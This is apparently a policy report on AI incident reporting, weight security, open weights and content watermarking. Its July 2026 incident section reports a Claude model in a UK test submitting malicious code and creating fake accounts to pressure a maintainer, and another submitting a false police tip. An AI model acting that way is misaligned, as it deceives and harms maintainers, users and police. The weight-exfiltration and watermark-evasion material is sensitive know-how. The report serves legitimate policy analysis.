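In both the White House and Seoul commitments, companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, which many software firms do by paying bounties. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly similarly encouraged channels for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents.

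An employee who learns of a danger inside a company faces a harder choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. In the Paris Call, policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for people who want to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is the firmest promise in the declaration's passage on information sharing, as it states who commits and what they will provide.

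These channels are limited because many potential whistleblowers work in the United States, which did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but only policy makers promised the channels. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to send a warning to London or Paris, but no British or French official could protect that engineer from being fired in California. California's own frontier AI law, SB 53, does include whistleblower protections.

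### What counts as an incident

Governments can't pool incident reports unless they agree on what an incident is. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or other legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

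*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out a reporting form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The fields cover what happened, who was harmed and how badly, and details of the system involved. If two countries use the form, an analyst can put their reports in the same table. But the OECD does not say who has to fill it in or how soon, and a government can adopt it without requiring anyone to report incidents.

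If a model tries to sabotage a program and somebody catches it in time, the event is probably a hazard rather than an incident. A country that collected only incidents would miss it, although near misses are often the best evidence available before a disaster.

### Deadlines

The non-binding instruments set no reporting deadlines. California and New York have set them by law, building partly on earlier voluntary practice. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York's law gives them 72 hours. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

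| Text | Who tells whom | What they share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Companies to the US government | Training plans, security measures, test results | Quarterly, under a proposed rule |
| White House commitments | Companies to one another and to governments | Risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards | None |
| Hiroshima Code | Developers to industry, governments, researchers and the public | Similar, plus evaluation reports and incidents | None |
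| Seoul Commitments | Companies to the public and "trusted actors" | How they assess and manage risks | None |
| Order 14409 | Volunteers to a federal clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities | 30 days to set it up, none for reports |
| Call for Control | Governments, recipient unclear | "Serious safety incidents" | None |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments, in any direction | Serious cyber and control incidents, precursor signals | "Timely" |
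| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers theft of model weights and loss of control, if either leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, which counts if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

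### Two incidents from July 2026

In a July 2026 test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Anthropic notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, October 2026). The episode became public in August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

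The maintainer had the most urgent need to know, because accepting the code would have passed it on to the project's users. None of the thirteen texts specifically requires a warning to the person a model has targeted. Anthropic needed to know next, since the same model might do the same thing elsewhere. But most of the clauses deal with companies informing governments, and here a government body had the information first. The institute could have told other governments under the Bletchley plan to share test results, but that plan had no deadline.

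Once Anthropic knew about the incident, its White House promise to work towards sharing information applied, as did the Hiroshima Code's request to report incidents. Neither specified which authority to contact or how quickly. California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have applied either, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived someone other than its developer.

The Paris Call came four months too late to apply to this case, but it fits the facts well. Britain and Anthropic signed it, and the event was arguably both a cyber and a control incident. Even if the Call had applied, Britain and Anthropic would only have recognised the value of sharing timely information.

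In the second case, also in July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the wider problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

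The police should have been the first to hear that the tip was false, before a detective could act on it. Again, no text set a deadline for telling them. The false tip would not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident because it injured nobody.

Even a law that covered such cases might not have helped much. Suppose a company discovers a false tip 55 days after its model sent it, and tells the police on day 60. It would meet a 15-day deadline but miss a 72-hour one by two days. Under either deadline, the police would have spent most of the two months without knowing the tip was false, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies detect errors sooner. It even gives them a slight incentive not to look too hard for errors.

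A duty to monitor would deal with that directly. In action 2 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 asks developers to watch for incidents after deployment, but that wording may not cover a company's own evaluations and internal use, where Anthropic found these problems.

### Trade secrets, classification and antitrust

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment not to report incidents. A useful report may reveal that an unreleased model exists, what tools it has or which customer was using it. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company will want a promise of confidentiality before it shares anything. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for similar reasons. The exemption probably makes reports franker, but it leaves the public dependent on what the state chooses to release.

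Classification helps prevent leaks, but it also keeps information from people who could use it. If an institute classifies a finding about a model's hacking ability, as Pistillo and Stix would allow, it can send the finding to cleared officials and to allies with the right agreements, but not easily to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. The institute could write two versions, a classified one with the method and a short unclassified one with the warning.

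Antitrust law complicates information sharing between companies. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of sensitive commercial information can be used as evidence of such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

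The suit is about slowing down, and the plaintiffs' theory does not obviously extend to incident reports. Telling a rival "this prompt defeats our safeguards, so check yours" restricts no one's output. The antitrust risk grows if the message adds "and we are delaying our release by six weeks", because the rival can use that date to plan its own launch. If several companies then agree to delay together, that is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to examine.

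Supporters of an exemption can point out that even a weak lawsuit is expensive and that successful private plaintiffs can recover triple damages, so cautious lawyers may block harmless exchanges of information. Opponents can reply that an exemption could shelter companies that use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

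In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance saying that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance for AI would probably be enough for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents, provided that companies kept prices, customers and release plans out of their reports. It would help much less with a joint pause, for which Amodei's request for a waiver is more persuasive.

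### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent government-to-government arrangement lies outside the thirteen texts. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Both governments announced an agreement at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The American statement refers to a channel for "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

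The United States and China have agreed to set up an alert channel, but that is some way short of having a working one. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that, in an interview Axios published on 3 October, Bessent still spoke of planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He may have recorded the interview earlier, but in a speech released on 10 November he again described the channel as something the two sides expected to establish. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying it would let either country "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle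 alerts. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The public statements leave open what counts as serious and what an alert must contain. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, settles some of these points for nuclear accidents. It lists what a notice must include, such as the time and place of the accident and its likely cause. Even this binding treaty sets no limit in hours, however, and requires only that states give notice "forthwith".

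Mistrust is an obstacle to sharing information. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition and accusations of AI theft, but also experts who still see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. A government that reports an accident reveals to its main rival what its models can do and where its controls failed. It will be most reluctant to report when the model is new and powerful, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

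The US government also has to learn of an incident before it can alert the Chinese government. It no longer receives regular information about the largest models under Order 14110, which Trump revoked, and the order's reporting duties never covered incidents. California may pass the reports it receives to federal officials but does not have to.

China has a similar problem with open-weight models. Brown reports Bessent's view that the Chinese government did not realise how powerful its open models were until events such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If a downloaded copy causes harm in a third country, neither the developer nor the Chinese government may know about it, and the victim is more likely to report it first.

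## Protecting model weights and the AI supply chain

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and ban those who misuse it. These safeguards depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. If the company behind Kestrel, the hypothetical model that is good at hacking, decided after testing not to release it, someone who stole the weights could release it anyway.

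According to *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while generating text with such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to generate text. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

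According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights were on a public forum within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved breaking into the developer's network.

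### How weights get out

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, the vast majority of which attackers have already used somewhere. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in out-of-date software, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. Some of the tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

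Insiders can steal model weights without breaking in. An employee might take a bribe, give in to blackmail, or have applied for the job in order to steal. The experts disagreed about many of the 38 methods, especially those that only states use, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Attackers can also get in through a developer's suppliers. Developers use code and chips made by others, often in a rented data centre, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. RAND advises well-defended companies to monitor the full supply chain, including air conditioning equipment.

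An imitator can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the imitator sends a strong model a huge number of requests, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it may have the original's skills without its refusals, because the imitator chooses which answers to train on. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, although most of the experts were very unsure how well it would work.

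Weights are easier to defend in one respect because they are a single large file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up on the techniques and know-how behind the models, points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of what a rival would need to train a similar model.

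### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
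| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Several people to approve sensitive access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
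| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives to stealing the model. A leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, and an SL4 system should stop most of them. That state might still get through if it made one company a top priority and built tools for that target.

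Hardware limits work because weights are much bigger than the text a model produces. Kestrel has 300 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 600 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in 80 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Now suppose Kestrel is serving 1,000 customers at once, each receiving 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token. All of that text comes to only 0.2 megabytes per second. If the hardware caps output at 0.4 megabytes per second, customers notice nothing, but a thief using the spare capacity needs

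600 gigabytes ÷ 0.2 megabytes per second = 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about nine days, which still gives the company's security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

The levels are rougher than they look in the table. SL3 covers both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs because stopping either costs about the same, although the protections only partly overlap. RAND also stresses that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a company could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still have a badly configured server.

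There is little public evidence of how well developers protect their model weights, and the scores that outside groups give them depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. The clearest statements come from the companies themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic meant these protections to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. This level of protection is close to SL3, but slightly short of it on insiders.

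The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale directly, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations were for developers in general, and outsiders can't tell from them what level Google had reached.

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5, the highest security level on its scale, was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Two years later, specialists were still drafting its requirements. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cautiously describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" the top states' highest-priority operations.

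### What the texts ask of companies

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". This included limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and working with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

The Seoul companies repeated the main promise almost word for word in 2024. They also agreed to explain how they would use measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" to keep risks below their own thresholds. This addition is useful because it treats theft as one way a model can become dangerous. A company that sets a threshold for a model's hacking ability should then consider who might steal the model as well as who might buy access to it.

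The word "unreleased" presumably refers to the weights rather than the model. Otherwise the promise would stop applying as soon as a company put a model on sale, even if the weights never left its data centre.

Action 6 of the G7's Hiroshima Code is broader. It covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats throughout a system's life, and extends to algorithms, servers and datasets. The G7 also asks developers to assess their cybersecurity risks, manage known vulnerabilities and review their protections regularly.

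Biden took a different approach in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report who held the weights and how they were protected. According to the text in the Federal Register, companies also had to report how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", since an attacker who can't steal a model might try to corrupt it. But the order did not require any particular level of security, so a company with SL1 protections could comply by describing them honestly.

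The most practical advice comes from a document outside the thirteen texts, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies advise developers to hold suppliers to the same security standards they apply to themselves, keep track of their models and data, and use cryptographic fingerprints to check whether anyone has altered a model file. They also warn that attackers can reconstruct a model by querying it, so developers should monitor the query interface as well as the servers.

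Much of this guidance is good practice for any software company, which makes it easy to adopt. The agencies wrote it for everyone who builds AI systems, including small firms that rent a model, so it unsurprisingly doesn't require defences against the world's best spies.

None of these texts names a security level, RAND's or any other, so the placements below are estimates based on the attackers and protections each text mentions.

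| Text | Request about weights | Place on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, limit access | Insiders suggest SL3, but there is no minimum |
| Seoul Commitments | The same investment, plus security controls tied to risk thresholds | Same, unless a company sets a level itself |
| Hiroshima Code | Physical, digital and insider-threat controls | Same, with more of SL3's categories |
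| Order 14110 (revoked) | Report who holds the weights and how they protect them | No minimum |
| 2023 secure-development guidelines | Good practice throughout a system's life | Mostly SL1 and SL2 |

The commitments mention insiders, and RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 upwards. But companies promise only to invest in safeguards, and they can invest a great deal without reaching SL3. A company that hires two people to look for suspicious downloads has arguably met this commitment.

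A text could name the attackers a company will resist instead of the equipment it will use, for example by promising that "our most capable models will resist organised criminals". That promise would still mean something after the equipment had changed, which answers the fair argument for the vague wording that a fixed level would become outdated. It would also reveal no technical details, so it wouldn't help attackers in the way that a published list of defences might. An outside assessor would have to check the promise, because a company can't demonstrate security by the absence of any known theft.

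### When theft became a matter for states

In 2023 and 2024, the texts mostly treated securing model weights as a company's duty to the public. By 2026, governments were describing AI technology as a national asset that rivals were trying to take.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but nothing later in the White House text tells developers to improve their security. Section 4 instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would cover a spy who used an AI agent to steal model weights, but not one who broke the same laws to steal them without using AI.

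Trump's scheme for early government access could make theft easier. RAND's list of attack methods includes exploiting additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. If access means giving an agency a copy of the weights, thieves could steal them from the agency as well as from the developer. The order calls for protections against hacking and insiders during the access period but does not specify how strong they must be.

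On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

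The Chinese officials have a point, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and developers often use it to make small versions of their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, but only in their terms of service. The American case is stronger on how the copying took place. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes campaigns that OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented, in which distributed networks of accounts hid where the requests came from. This concealment is some evidence that the people involved did not consider the practice fully acceptable.

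Ordinary security measures don't help much against these networks. One of RAND's SL3 protections limits how many answers a single login can receive. If the limit is 1,000 answers a day, an imitator with 10,000 accounts can still collect ten million a day. The developer has to notice that the accounts are working together, and American companies have started sharing information to help them do this.

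Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan similarly thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far and that published Chinese research contains genuine advances, though he considers the distillation campaigns serious and thinks companies should prevent them. If he is right, even stopping distillation completely would only slow Chinese companies down.

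### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica covers the whole supply chain. The US State Department convened its first summit on 12 December 2025, and ten more countries signed the founding declaration in June 2026, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. The EU joined the same month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* includes "frontier foundation models" in a list that runs from minerals refining and energy to software. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On protecting sensitive technologies, they say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies.

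The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes further but has fewer signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out the two kinds of asset the declaration covers.

The first category is sensitive technologies, including software, materials, components and knowledge. A technology qualifies if its theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a major military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications and energy networks, where disruption or hostile control could damage the signatories' economies.

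The weights of a leading model clearly fit the declaration's description of sensitive technologies. The signatories are concerned at least partly with attacks by states, which would call for SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. But the declaration relies on each country's own policies and calls for stronger enforcement of them, so a government with weak rules on securing AI models could enforce them vigorously with little effect.

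The declaration also proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of "super intelligence" in key sectors of the economy
- supply chain cooperation across the layers of AI technology
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of super intelligence

The last group is the obvious place to discuss stolen weights. It could do things that no company can do alone, since governments can share intelligence about foreign hackers, vet suppliers in several countries and prosecute spies. The State Department said that the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", but at the time of signing the working groups were only proposals.

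The declaration doesn't name China, as Bureaucracy Times points out, but the Chinese government took it to be about China. Its Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. The article argues that excluding China would raise costs, slow development and deprive the other countries' companies of a large market. A shorter commentary the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

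The group's exclusivity is hard to deny, since "trusted partners" only means something if other countries are not trusted. The economic argument is also plausible, especially for companies that sell to both sides. But the newspaper also dismisses the declaration as feeble, and a feeble agreement is unlikely to do as much damage as the newspaper predicts. China itself restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, which is the kind of leverage the signatories say they want to escape.

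The American strategy may also be less about exclusion than the newspaper suggests. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concludes that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors and is concentrating on staying ahead. It cites the US decision in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. On this reading, China can buy good chips as long as the United States has better ones. Theft of model weights is a problem for such a strategy, because the thief gets the current model rather than an older one.

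### Open weights

Everything so far concerns developers that want to keep their weights secret, but many don't. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and others have published weights for anyone to download, and a company can do this without breaking any promise to protect "unreleased" weights.

The case for keeping weights secret is that publication cannot be undone. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict it the same day. Once the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people can retrain the model to remove its refusals. RAND concludes that, before publishing weights, developers should consider whether the model's risks justify controlling access, because securing the remaining copies afterwards is pointless.

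Supporters of open weights reply that when weights are secret, the public has to trust the companies. With the weights, a university can look inside a model, repeat an experiment on the same version and publish embarrassing results without asking permission. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. Price also matters. Chan reports that developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese open models because they perform well at little or no cost, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

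In Order 14110, Biden took no position on open model weights himself but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and report its recommendations. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended monitoring the risks and not restricting open weights for the time being. Its main test was how much risk publishing the weights adds compared with closed models and existing tools.

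That seems like the right test, but the answer changes as models improve. Publishing a model slightly worse than one already available for download adds very little risk, but publishing the first model that can reliably break into hospital networks could add a great deal. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models, many of them open, were several months or more behind the best American ones. If that gap holds, keeping a leading model's weights secret delays the free release of a similar ability by some months. That delay is much more valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

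The argument about scrutiny depends on how much access outsiders can get when the weights aren't published. A developer could let researchers study the weights on a secure machine and guarantee in writing that they may publish their findings. This would answer part of the objection, though the developer would still choose the researchers. Even publishing the weights may not allow full scrutiny, since companies that do so often withhold the training data.

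International texts barely address this dispute. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (the Paris Call of November 2026), as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, acknowledge that the removal of safeguards is a risk they should address while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They promise nothing specific about the theft of weights. The Seoul Commitments may have more effect on open-weight releases, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, and the companies that signed agreed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

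American policy favors both restricting access to models and releasing them openly. Chan suggests that the government offer companies incentives to release strong open models, because Chinese ones are winning users around the world, including in Silicon Valley. But the six companies in the September advisory could also download an American model released for that reason, without having to set up fake accounts.

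## Watermarks, labels and the origin of content

The provenance clauses cover the pictures, recordings and text that a model produces, which reach customers even when the developer keeps the weights secure. Their purpose is to let anyone who comes across a piece of content find out whether AI made it, and sometimes whose AI.

Suppose a traveller sees a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded railway station. The AI tool's developer can leave three kinds of mark for the traveller to find: a visible label, signed metadata and a hidden watermark.

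### Labels, signatures and hidden patterns

The simplest way to mark AI-generated content is with a label people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. People don't need software to notice the label, but anyone can cut it out in seconds.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so developers add a digital signature that reveals tampering. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works like this:

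1. The tool records some facts about the picture, for example that a generative model made it, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel.
3. It puts the facts and the hash in a record called a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate from a recognised authority says who owns that key.
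4. It stores the manifest in the file. A program that later edits the picture can add its own signed manifest, which refers back to the earlier one.
5. The traveller's software checks the signature and the certificate, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the picture since the tool signed it, but the recorded facts may still be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A missing manifest proves even less, because a screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads.

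A hidden watermark survives a screenshot because the tool embeds it in the picture itself, changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. But a detector usually needs a secret key that the developer keeps, and it returns a probability, whereas a signature check returns a clear yes or no.

### How to hide a watermark in text

Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so of the two invisible marks, only a hidden watermark works. Text also has no pixels to adjust, so *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the choice of words instead.

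A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several reasonable candidates for the next one. Before each choice, watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The split looks random and changes at every step. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. If "large" and "big" would work equally well, the model tends to pick whichever is green.

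Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens tested, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens in the text. A person who has never seen the lists will hit green about γT times by luck. The top of the fraction is the surplus over that number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a lucky or unlucky streak.

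Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list and 130 green tokens:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, at which roughly one unmarked text in 30,000 triggers a false alarm. Even at that rate, a school system that tested a million essays that pupils wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 30.

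Shortening the text lowers z even if the share of green tokens stays the same. At 65% green, as in the example, z equals 0.3 × √T, so z is 3.0 for 100 tokens and 2.1 for 50.

Paraphrasing does more damage because each green list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one word also spoils the test for the next. Suppose a paraphrase leaves half of the 200 tokens undisturbed. Those 100 still contain about 65 green tokens, but the other 100 contain only the 50 or so expected by chance, so the total is 115 and z falls to 2.1. A text of 800 tokens paraphrased to the same degree would score 4.2 again. This agrees well with a second study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which found that detectors needed 800 tokens on average after strong paraphrasing by people. Translation replaces every token and leaves essentially nothing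 to detect.

The method also needs the model to have a choice of words. After "the capital of France is", there is only one good next word, whatever its colour. According to Android Authority, Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is weaker in factual passages for this reason, and that detection doesn't work well on small samples.

Large developers now use similar methods. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would also watermark their text. Raschka explains that Claude's secret key and the most recent tokens produce a score for each candidate word, and the model is more likely to choose words with favourable scores. Length and paraphrasing should affect such a watermark much as they affect the method above.

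Some users objected that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it nudges the model's word choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She was defending her own work, but in an earlier live trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers.

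### What the voluntary texts ask for

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised mechanisms to show users when "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, using provenance data, watermarking or both. They also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular item. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The promise does not cover text, and it applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, so a company that never finished developing one would not have to apply it to any system.

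In 2024, the Seoul companies repeated the basic promise, again only for audio and visual content, but left out the checking tools. Action 7 of the Hiroshima Code calls for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible", such as watermarking, and is not limited to any medium.

The part of Biden's Executive Order 14110 on labelling and provenance assigned work to federal officials and did not require companies to mark anything. In the order, Biden promised that his administration would "help develop effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms". The order's definition of generative AI, as published in the Federal Register, includes text. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on existing methods of authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and guidance was to follow. NIST published the final report in November 2024, two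 months before Trump revoked the order.

Governments wrote the broadest clauses at the United Nations. General Assembly resolution 78/265 encourages member states to promote tools "such as watermarking or labelling" that help users tell authentic digital content from AI-generated content. The Global Digital Compact, adopted six months later, calls on companies to develop such techniques and to report publicly on what they are doing.

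*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* is not among the thirteen texts, but it also deals with provenance. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It covers audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials say and do, or that mislead people about how to vote. The signatories, including TikTok, Meta, X and Snap, promised to try to detect such content on their platforms and to attach provenance signals to what their own tools made. The commitments ran only through 2024.

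| Text | Content covered | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Image, audio, video | Companies that generate content |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Image, audio, video, text | US agencies |
| Hiroshima Code | Any | Developers, at the G7's request |
| Munich accord | Image, audio, video about elections | Generators and platforms |
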